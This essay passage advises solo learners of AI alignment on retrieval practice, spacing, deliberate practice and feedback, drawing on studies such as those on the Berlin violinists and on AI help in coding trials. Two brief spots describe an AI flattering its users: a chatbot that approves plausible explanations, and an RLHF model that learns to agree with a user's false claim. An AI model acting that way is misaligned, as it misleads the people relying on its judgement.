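People learning alignment also need to apply what they know to unfamiliar problems. Pan and Rickard (2018), in *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, describe recall from memory as one of the most potent techniques known to learning science, but treat transfer to other contexts as a separate question. The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Recall practice helped Karpicke's students answer questions that connected ideas from a science text. But in four experiments by Tran, Rohrer and Pashler, practice at recalling a set of statements did not make students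 better at drawing logical conclusions from them.

### The dispute over complex material

In 2015, Tamara van Gog and John Sweller, who had run the early algebra experiments on worked examples, argued in *Not New, but Nearly Forgotten* that the benefit of testing shrinks or disappears as material becomes more complex. Facts about sea otters are simple in this sense because each can be learned without the others, while the lines of a proof or a program make sense only together. According to Matuschak's notes on the article, almost all the research on testing had used fairly simple material. Van Gog and Sweller also found studies from 1914 and 1917 in which recall helped less with connected text than with nonsense syllables.

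Van Gog and Sweller defined complexity as element interactivity, the number of things a learner has to consider at once. The Spanish word for "cat" is a single item. For a beginner, solving a/b = c for a involves about a dozen items, such as the symbols and the rules for moving them. For someone who knows algebra, the same equation is one familiar item. So an equation from an alignment paper could be complex for one reader and simple for another.

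Their main evidence was eight experiments in which people learned from worked examples. University students learned to find faults in electrical circuits, vocational students learned to calculate probabilities, and primary-school children learned to read bus timetables. Some learners only studied examples, while others spent part of the time solving problems or recalling an example. The testing groups did no better on the final test in any of the eight experiments.

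De Jonge, Tabbers and Rikers had students read a 60-sentence text about black holes for 15 minutes, then either keep reading or fill in missing words for another 15. Filling in the words gave no advantage. When they repeated the experiment with the sentences scrambled, students who had filled in the words forgot less over the following week. Van Gog and Sweller argue that this is because recall makes people organise disconnected material, which is unnecessary when a text already has a clear structure.

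Karpicke and another colleague published a reply with several objections:

- Van Gog and Sweller gave no way to measure element interactivity, so they classified studies inconsistently.
- None of the worked-example experiments compared simple material with complex material.
- The review left out studies in which recall had helped people learn complex texts.
- The experiments that failed used unsuitable practice. People either filled in single words or tried to recall something immediately after seeing it.

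They also reanalysed the data from the worked-example experiments and found a small positive effect of testing. In *How complex should tasks be for test-enhanced learning?*, Matuschak mostly sides with Karpicke and considers the claim about complex tasks "at best only sometimes true".

Karpicke has the better case on texts, since his experiments found large benefits with science texts and questions that required inference. On problem solving, the two sides are close, since one sees no benefit and the other sees a small one. Either way, a beginner has little reason to expect a large gain from solving problems instead of studying another example.

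### Mathematics and code

For alignment, this means retrieval practice should work well for learning definitions, the argument of a paper, the order of the steps in a method, and what each symbol in an equation stands for. Its value for other material is uncertain. A few minutes of recall in the weeks after the session on RLHF would probably have helped the BlueDot Impact participants who could no longer describe the method's steps.

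Proofs and programs are closer to the electrical circuits. A beginner who has just read the code for an attention head may learn as much from reading a second example as from immediately trying to reproduce the first. Trying again a few days later is different because the learner then has to reconstruct the code instead of copying it from recent memory. No experiment seems to have tested this with machine-learning code. Even if the later attempt teaches the learner little, it will show them which lines they have forgotten.

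Checking the answer is important in both cases. Students in the first experiments benefited from recall without feedback, but they were recalling simple texts and got 70% right. Other research suggests that feedback mainly helps with items people couldn't recall at first, so someone who can reproduce only a third of a derivation needs to go back to the source.

### Spacing

Spacing means spreading study of the same material over time. Reading a paper four times in one evening helps with a discussion that night, just as rereading the passages helped students on the five-minute test. People usually remember more in the long run if they spread those four readings over several weeks. The best gap between study sessions is longer when the knowledge has to last longer.

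Roediger and Karpicke's results suggest that the first review should come soon after reading. Students' recall of a passage they had reread fell by 27 percentage points between the tests at five minutes and two days, but by only another 12 over the next five days. A learner who waits a fortnight will therefore have to relearn much of the paper instead of practising what they still know.

A paper that many alignment learners read is the one in which OpenAI described InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. A possible schedule for reviewing it would be:

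| Time since reading | Review | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close the paper, write down everything you remember, then check it | 15 |
| 2 days | Answer the practice questions without notes | 10 |
| 1 week | Answer them again and write the code from memory | 10 |
| 1 month | Answer the questions you have got wrong before | 5 |
| 3 months | Explain the whole method in a few sentences | 5 |

These dates are a reasonable guess, and nobody appears to have tested them with alignment papers. Being a few days late does little harm. A learner who can't answer a question should reread the relevant part of the paper and try again two days later.

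The reviews take 45 minutes per paper, which is about 9% of an eight-hour week for someone who reads one paper a week. That is little time for the knowledge it should preserve, but it adds up over a long curriculum. If reviews added 9% to ARENA's 384 hours, the course would take about 52 weeks instead of 48. At ML Safety Scholars' weekly dropout rate, 7% of learners would finish instead of 9%. The actual effect could be better or worse, since reviewing might encourage some people and bore others. Learners could drop the optional readings to avoid taking longer.

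### Questions for one paper

Good questions cover the reasons for each step as well as the steps themselves. For the InstructGPT paper, they might be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What are the three stages of training? | The model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. |
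| Why train a reward model instead of asking people to rate every answer? | Reinforcement learning needs far more ratings than people could provide. |
| Why does training penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier version? | The model might otherwise find strange answers that the reward model scores highly but people would dislike. |
| The reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1. How likely does it consider it that a person would prefer the first? | About 73%, which is 1 / (1 + *e*^−1). |
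| A model trained this way agrees with a user's false claim. How might it have learned to do that? | If people preferred answers that agreed with them, the reward model learned to score such answers highly. |

The last question asks the learner to apply the method to a case, which is closer to what a researcher does. For the code, the learner could write the function that trains the reward model on pairs of answers:

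```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

def reward_loss(preferred, rejected):
    # Small when the preferred answer scores higher
    return -F.logsigmoid(preferred - rejected).mean()
```

The calculation is only one line, but a person can't write it reliably without knowing what the reward model predicts. They can check it with the scores from the fourth question. With a preferred score of 2 and a rejected score of 1, the loss should be about 0.31 (−ln 0.73).

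People who use flashcard software usually put one small fact on each card. Matuschak thinks the research on this is mixed, since small questions may not prepare people for larger tasks. It seems sensible to combine several short questions on the parts of a method with one or two longer ones that need all the parts together.

Matuschak and the physicist Michael Nielsen built review questions into Quantum Country, a free online introduction to quantum computing. Readers answer questions between passages of the text, and the site invites them back to answer the same questions at increasing intervals. An alignment curriculum could do the same, which would save solo learners from having to write questions and schedule reviews. They would still have to come back for the reviews, and someone who has stopped opening the curriculum can ignore a reminder as easily as a planning prompt.

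### Finished exercises and AI help

Recent studies suggest that people who get help from a chatbot can finish more work but learn less from it, so a completed exercise is now weaker evidence of learning.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic with 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

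All 26 people with the AI assistant completed the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 (85%) without it. But the AI group did worse on the quiz, where Anthropic reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The effect size was 0.74, but with so few people the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

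The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned. So a solo learner who has an LLM fix every failing test in an ARENA notebook may skip a useful part of the exercise.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did with the assistant.

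| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
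| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. All 24 had finished the work, so finishing it didn't show that someone understood the library. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more interested in the library, so asking better questions might not have raised the others' scores.

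The quiz came directly after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people remembered later. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested programming students immediately after the session and again later, asking them to recall a line of code they had submitted. In the first test, 22 of the 26 who had worked without AI could do so accurately, compared with 14 of the 29 who had used ChatGPT. In the later test, one student in the group without AI couldn't recall any line, compared with 12 in the ChatGPT group. This gap is unsurprising because people forget code they didn't write, but the students without AI also scored higher on the whole quiz both times.

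AI help can improve or reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained after a week. The gain was mainly among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they had to work without it. The overview also reports trials with 1,222 people in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

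Some evidence suggests the same pattern appears outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working with an on-screen graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. On placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised.

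The researchers then checked whether students answered correctly on the placement tests. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% on supervised tests but rose by 85% on unsupervised tests. If 60% of answers had been correct before, that share would fall to about 53% on supervised tests and rise to about 74% on unsupervised ones. An organiser who saw only the unsupervised results would conclude that students were learning more.

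The fall on supervised tests is less certain than the change in study time. It is based on 6,698 answers, and the true drop in the odds of a correct answer could be as small as 2% or as large as 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI, and the records of study time and test answers come from different groups of students. They argue that only AI use could explain why results on supervised and unsupervised tests moved in opposite directions. But AI use during unsupervised tests would raise those scores even if something else had caused the fall on supervised tests. For example, if students had become worse at reading, they would also do worse on word problems than on graphs, and using a chatbot could hide this on unsupervised tests. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

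The randomised trials are therefore the better evidence that AI help can weaken the link between finishing and learning. If ARENA adds progress trackers and more solo learners reach the last exercise than in earlier years, the increase could come from better material or from better coding assistants. Completion rates from before and after 2022 aren't comparable unless someone also tests what the finishers know.

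A solo learner could make this check without a proctor by marking an exercise as done when the tests pass, and as learned only after rewriting its main function a week later with the assistant turned off. ARENA's tests would show whether the new version works. For a set of 20 exercises, rewriting the main function from one exercise in four would take five short sessions and give a fair idea of how much of the set they could do alone.

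## Deliberate practice and the need for feedback

Rewriting old exercises from memory shows learners what they can't yet do. To improve, they need deliberate practice, which is repeated practice designed to fix a specific weakness, with feedback. The psychologist Anders Ericsson developed the idea by studying musicians and argued that deliberate practice accounts for most of the difference between good and outstanding performers. Later studies found a weaker link between practice and performance. Hardly any of them covered work like AI research, where people may wait months to learn whether they made a good decision.

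### The Berlin violinists

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) compared three groups of ten violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Professors thought the students in the first group could become international soloists. The second group were good violinists from the same department. The third group came from the music education department, which had lower admission standards, and would probably become teachers.

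Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since taking up the violin. By the age of 18, the best violinists had practised an average of 7,410 hours, the good ones 5,301 and the future teachers 3,420. Estimates from ten middle-aged members of two leading Berlin orchestras averaged 7,336 hours, almost the same as the best students'. Ericsson and his colleagues concluded that past and current practice could largely account for differences in performance, even among elite musicians.

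They measured practice alone because students could do as much of it as they liked, and 27 of the 30 gave it the highest rating for improving their playing. Its average rating was 9.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.7 for playing alone for fun, which looks much the same to an observer.

The students also kept a diary for a week, which showed they had overestimated their practice. The two stronger groups had estimated 29.8 hours of practice alone in a typical week but recorded 24.3. The future teachers had estimated 13.4 and recorded 9.3. Ericsson and colleagues suspected that the estimates reflected how much the students wanted to practise. If a solo learner who plans to study eight hours a week makes the same error as the stronger violinists, they will study for about six and a half, and ARENA's 384 hours will take 59 weeks instead of 48.

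### Practice with and without a teacher

According to the 1993 article, people improve most when:

- they pay attention and try to do better;
- the task suits what they already know;
- they get immediate, informative feedback;
- they repeat the same or similar tasks.

Ordinary work rarely meets these conditions. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches, of which perhaps one or two test a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher, the batter could face several hundred.

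The article also describes deliberate practice as something a teacher designs for a student to do between lessons. But the interviewers asked the violinists only about solitary practice, regardless of who had designed it. In later work, Ericsson sometimes required a teacher and sometimes allowed performers to design the practice themselves. He eventually introduced separate terms, which *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) defines. The table applies them to someone who keeps mixing up array dimensions in PyTorch.

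| Type of practice | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A qualified teacher chooses the goal and the exercises for one person | An experienced researcher spots the problem, sets ten short exercises on it and reviews the answers |
| Purposeful | The learner chooses a specific goal and gets feedback | The learner spots the problem and writes the ten exercises |
| Structured | A teacher or coach runs activities for a group | A class spends an hour on array dimensions |
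| Naive | The person simply does the activity | The learner moves on to the next notebook and hopes the problem goes away |

A solo learner can do purposeful practice but first has to notice what needs fixing. Ericsson and Harwell cite a study that filmed children aged seven to nine practising music alone. The children couldn't recognise their mistakes, so they played each piece through a few times and hardly improved.

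Long experience doesn't guarantee improvement either. In a study of pianists, older professionals had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours, compared with 17,927 for young experts, but played no better. Much of their practice since graduating had only maintained what they could already do.

### How much practice explains

In *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions*, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) combined 88 studies to measure how closely practice is related to performance. They counted as practice any structured activity meant to improve performance, whether or not a teacher had designed it.

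Their results are given as the share of variance in performance that practice explains, which is the square of the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.5 means that practice explains 25% of the variance. The last column below gives a more intuitive measure, the chance that someone who has practised more than average also performs better than average, assuming practice and performance both follow a bell curve. If they were unrelated, the chance would be 50%.

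| Field | Variance explained by practice | Chance of above-average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 24% | 66% |
| Music | 23% | 66% |
| Sport | 20% | 65% |
| Education | 5% | 57% |
| Professions | 1% | 53% |
| All fields | 14% | 62% |

These are the corrected shares from *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020). Each is within two percentage points of the original share for its field. *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (Macnamara, 2016) repeats the original shares.

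The low figures for education and professions describe differences between people, so they don't show that practice is useless there. If everyone in a class studies for about the same time, study time can't explain much of the difference in their grades, even if it taught them everything they know. Hambrick and colleagues accept that people need training to become experts and that it can improve performance enormously. In one of Ericsson's early experiments, a student practised memorising random digits for over 200 hours and went from recalling 7 digits to 79.

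The correlations could also overstate the effect of practice. People who improve quickly may practise longer because they enjoy it more or get more encouragement from teachers.

### The Cleveland replication

In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the violin study with 39 students in Cleveland, 13 in each group. In Berlin, the interviewers may have known which students were the best, and could have unintentionally influenced the students' estimates of their practice. In Cleveland, the interviewers didn't know this, and the students didn't know there were groups. The table gives the average hours of practice by age 18.

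| Violinists | Berlin, alone | Cleveland, alone | Cleveland, designed by a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 | 6,251 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 | 6,821 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 | 2,799 |

The best Cleveland violinists had practised less than the good ones, although chance could explain the difference. Both groups had practised far more than the less accomplished students. Practice alone explained 26% of the variance in skill, compared with 48% in Berlin.

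Macnamara and Maitra suggest that the Cleveland students may have been more advanced. They had successfully entered eight competitions on average, compared with about one for the Berlin students, and practice may matter less among people who are already very good. Both studies are too small to establish how much practice separates the best from the merely good, but they support the weaker claim that people who reach a high standard have usually practised much more than those who don't.

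Among the violinists, practice designed by a teacher explained 23% of the variance, no more than practising alone did, and the students considered it slightly less useful. This is mildly encouraging for solo learners, although all the violinists had teachers who could correct them every week.

### A dispute about definitions

Ericsson and Harwell objected that the 2014 analysis had counted many activities that were not deliberate practice. It included the hours nursing students spent in lectures and seminars, and the hours athletes spent watching their sport on television. They reanalysed only the 14 results in which the study measured performance reliably and people practised alone or with individual coaching to improve it. In these results, practice explained 29% of the variance in performance, about twice as much as before.

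The narrower definition of practice accounts for only part of this increase. Thirteen of the 14 results came from games, music and sport, where practice had already explained 20% to 24% of the variance under the broad definition. Leaving out nearly all the studies of education and professions would therefore have raised the average by itself. Squaring Ericsson and Harwell's correlations gives 25% for games, 50% for music (based on only three results) and 34% for sport, so the stricter criteria made almost no difference in games.

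They then raised the 29% to 61% by allowing for errors of measurement. People remember their past practice imperfectly, and performance varies from day to day, which makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities multiplied together. Reliability runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for a perfect measure. Ericsson and Harwell assumed 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance:

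0.54 / √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.78, and 0.78² is about 61%

Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8. Practice explains 46% of the variance in performance if the measures of practice and performance both have a reliability of 0.8, and 36% if both have a reliability of 0.9. The claim that practice accounts for most of the difference between people therefore depends on how accurately people remember their practice, which nobody has measured over a whole career.

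Hambrick and his colleagues also complain that the definition of deliberate practice kept changing. In 2014, Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies in their analysis, including his own studies of darts and Scrabble, which he had cited as evidence for it. Five years later, he and Harwell classed eight results as deliberate practice, and seven came from studies he had rejected. This is a fair criticism, because researchers can't test a theory if its supporters decide afterwards which studies count.

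Much of the dispute is therefore about definitions, but it matters more to a solo learner whether practice works without a teacher. In Ericsson and Harwell's reanalysis, practice correlated with performance at 0.56 with a coach and 0.51 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their examples of practice without a coach include chess, Scrabble, darts, bowling and running, all activities in which a score or a clock shows how well someone did. No study of a profession met their criteria, so the reanalysis doesn't show whether people can improve as researchers in the same way.

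### Learning more while feeling less sure

In 2011, Louis Deslauriers, Ellen Schelew and Carl Wieman compared two large sections of a first-year physics course at the University of British Columbia. For a week, an experienced lecturer taught one section as usual. In the other, less experienced instructors built the lessons around questions for students to work on and feedback on their answers. The second section did much better on a test of that week's material.

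The researchers taught that section themselves and did not randomly assign students to the two sections. The test also came soon after the lessons, so it didn't measure how much students would remember at the end of the year.

Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised experiment at Harvard. Students attended either a polished lecture or a class where they solved problems in groups, then swapped for the next topic. They scored higher on the material they had learned by solving problems, but felt they had learned more from the lecture. A clear lecture is easy to follow, so students can miss gaps in their understanding that they would notice when working on a problem.

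Solo learners who judge progress by feel could easily mistake ease for learning. Watching someone explain an ARENA solution feels smoother than spending an hour on code that doesn't work, so they may switch to videos and learn less. Rereading produces similar false confidence. To compare methods more reliably, they could study one exercise set from videos and attempt another themselves, then try a new problem on each topic a week later. The sets may differ in difficulty, so one comparison isn't conclusive, but it's more informative than how the sessions felt.

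Feeling stuck isn't evidence of learning either, because whether an hour was useful depends on what the learner can do afterwards. The Harvard students tried the problems and then had instructors explain the answers, but a solo learner can stay confused for an entire evening.

### Sources of feedback and what they miss

Solo learners can get feedback in several ways, and each misses some kinds of mistake.

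| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests supplied with an exercise | That the code gives a wrong answer, usually within seconds | Whether the learner understands the code, and errors in cases the tests don't cover |
| Reference solutions | A missing step or a simpler method | Which differences matter when the learner solved the problem in another way |
| Published results to reproduce | A mistake anywhere in the experiment | Where the mistake is, and whether the original result was right |
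| Written explanations for others to criticise | Gaps in an argument and misunderstood terms | Mistakes the critic shares, and whether the writer could do the work |

Reproducing a published result is the most demanding of these checks, because everything has to work together, and the hardest to interpret. Suppose a paper reports that a method detects 82% of a model's false statements, and a learner who tries it on 500 new false statements detects 79%. The learner's figure has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points, so the gap could be chance, but it could also come from a small bug. Testing more statements would reduce the role of chance, and checking each stage separately would help find a bug.

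A learner can get a matching number despite making mistakes. For example, accidentally including some of the test data in the training data will raise the score, which could hide another mistake that lowers it.

Learners often ask a chatbot to criticise their explanations because it answers immediately. It may approve an explanation that sounds plausible, especially if asked "Is this right?" Its answer is easier to check if the learner asks it to find the weakest step or to give a case where the explanation would predict the wrong result. A study partner or forum member replies more slowly but may notice that the learner has answered the wrong question.

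A learner could pass all of these checks and still lack skills that the exercises never require. According to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, participants mostly use the training settings that the exercises give them, and have little time to learn how to choose them or to tell whether bad settings are causing a problem. The exercises also leave out much of the work of collecting data and choosing hardware.

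### Coding skill and research judgement

Learning to code comes close to meeting Ericsson's conditions. A learner can attempt a small function, see it fail, change a line and try again, perhaps a hundred times in a week. Research judgement means choosing a worthwhile question, designing an experiment that could answer it, and deciding when to stop. A person might make only a few such decisions in a month, and the outcome is a poor guide to whether they were good, since an experiment can fail because the idea was wrong, the code was wrong, or the effect was too small to detect.

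Learners can get some feedback on their judgement sooner if, before each experiment, they write down what they expect and how confident they are. If they are 80% confident in each of 20 predictions, about 16 should come true. If only ten do, they are almost certainly overconfident. This also works for small experiments in an ARENA notebook, where learners can guess which attention head matters most before running the code. But it only tests how well they predict results. Learning whether an experiment was worth running usually requires feedback from a more experienced researcher.

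### Exercises or short projects

People in the field disagree about how soon learners should move from exercises to research. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* was written by a research manager at MATS (a fellowship for AI safety researchers) who has been both a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA. It would replace the taught weeks with four one-week projects. Three would cover interpretability, evaluations and fine-tuning, and the fourth would go to a topic of the participant's choice or to contributing to open-source software. An optional week beforehand would teach research tools and project management.

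Applicants would have to know the material in the ARENA notebooks already and pass a test on it. The proposal cites Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, who similarly advises studying the relevant material and then starting short projects.

The main argument for deliberate practice is that people get better at what they practise. One former ARENA participant, who has since completed MATS, said that solving ARENA's exercises had not noticeably improved their research. They thought most of the valuable material, mainly how transformers work and parts of the interpretability chapter, would fit into a week. They also argued that coding is the research skill AI agents can most easily take over, while asking good questions and designing experiments remain hard.

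Research on music gives this argument some support. Ericsson and Harwell describe a study of 16 musicians that tested sight-reading, which means playing an unfamiliar piece without preparation. Musicians who had spent more time accompanying others, which requires sight-reading, were better at it, with a correlation of 0.63. The correlation with time spent on deliberate practice was 0.32 and not statistically significant. With so few musicians, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

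A member of ARENA's staff replied that people at an early stage would probably need more help from teaching assistants if projects were less structured. He expected four weeks of projects to be more effective for people who already knew the material, but doubted that ARENA could find enough of them, because people "generally struggle to work through ARENA materials themselves". His comment is one of the few about solo completion from someone who sees the applications, though he gave no figures.

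Another commenter calculated that a disciplined person who spent one day every two weeks on a notebook would need most of a year to qualify. The MATS research manager replied that nobody needs to finish every notebook. By the end of the interpretability week, the manager had worked through only two of the five long ones, but could still help others with the rest as a teaching assistant after skimming the beginnings.

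Another commenter expected students to arrive at the projects with rusty knowledge and lose hours to software problems, and recommended specific projects of 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals. An organiser of ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA in Oxford, liked the idea of sprints but wanted them to follow courses like these, not replace them. ARBOx participants rated it 9.15 out of 10 on average for developing their technical skills, and none of the 19 who answered a survey wanted a shorter programme. But these are self-ratings, and the Harvard experiment showed that students can misjudge even which of two lessons taught them more.

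Both sides want people to learn the basics before starting a project, but they disagree about how much to learn and whether a programme should teach it or require it. The research on worked examples supports starting with structured material, since a beginner who doesn't know what an attention head does can't tell why an experiment on one has failed. But the same research found that guidance becomes less useful as people learn, so it doesn't support finishing 33 exercise sets before starting a project. No trial seems to have compared starting projects early with doing more exercises first among alignment learners.

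A small replication is probably the safest first project for someone working alone. For example, ARENA's introductory interpretability set guides learners step by step to the attention heads that help a small model continue a sequence it has already seen. A learner who has finished the set could look for such heads in a model from a different family, without the instructions. They would have to plan the steps and write the tests themselves, but they could check their findings against the earlier result. They could also predict what they will find before they start, and write up the result for others to criticise. At eight hours a week, a 20- to 30-hour project would take about three or four weeks.
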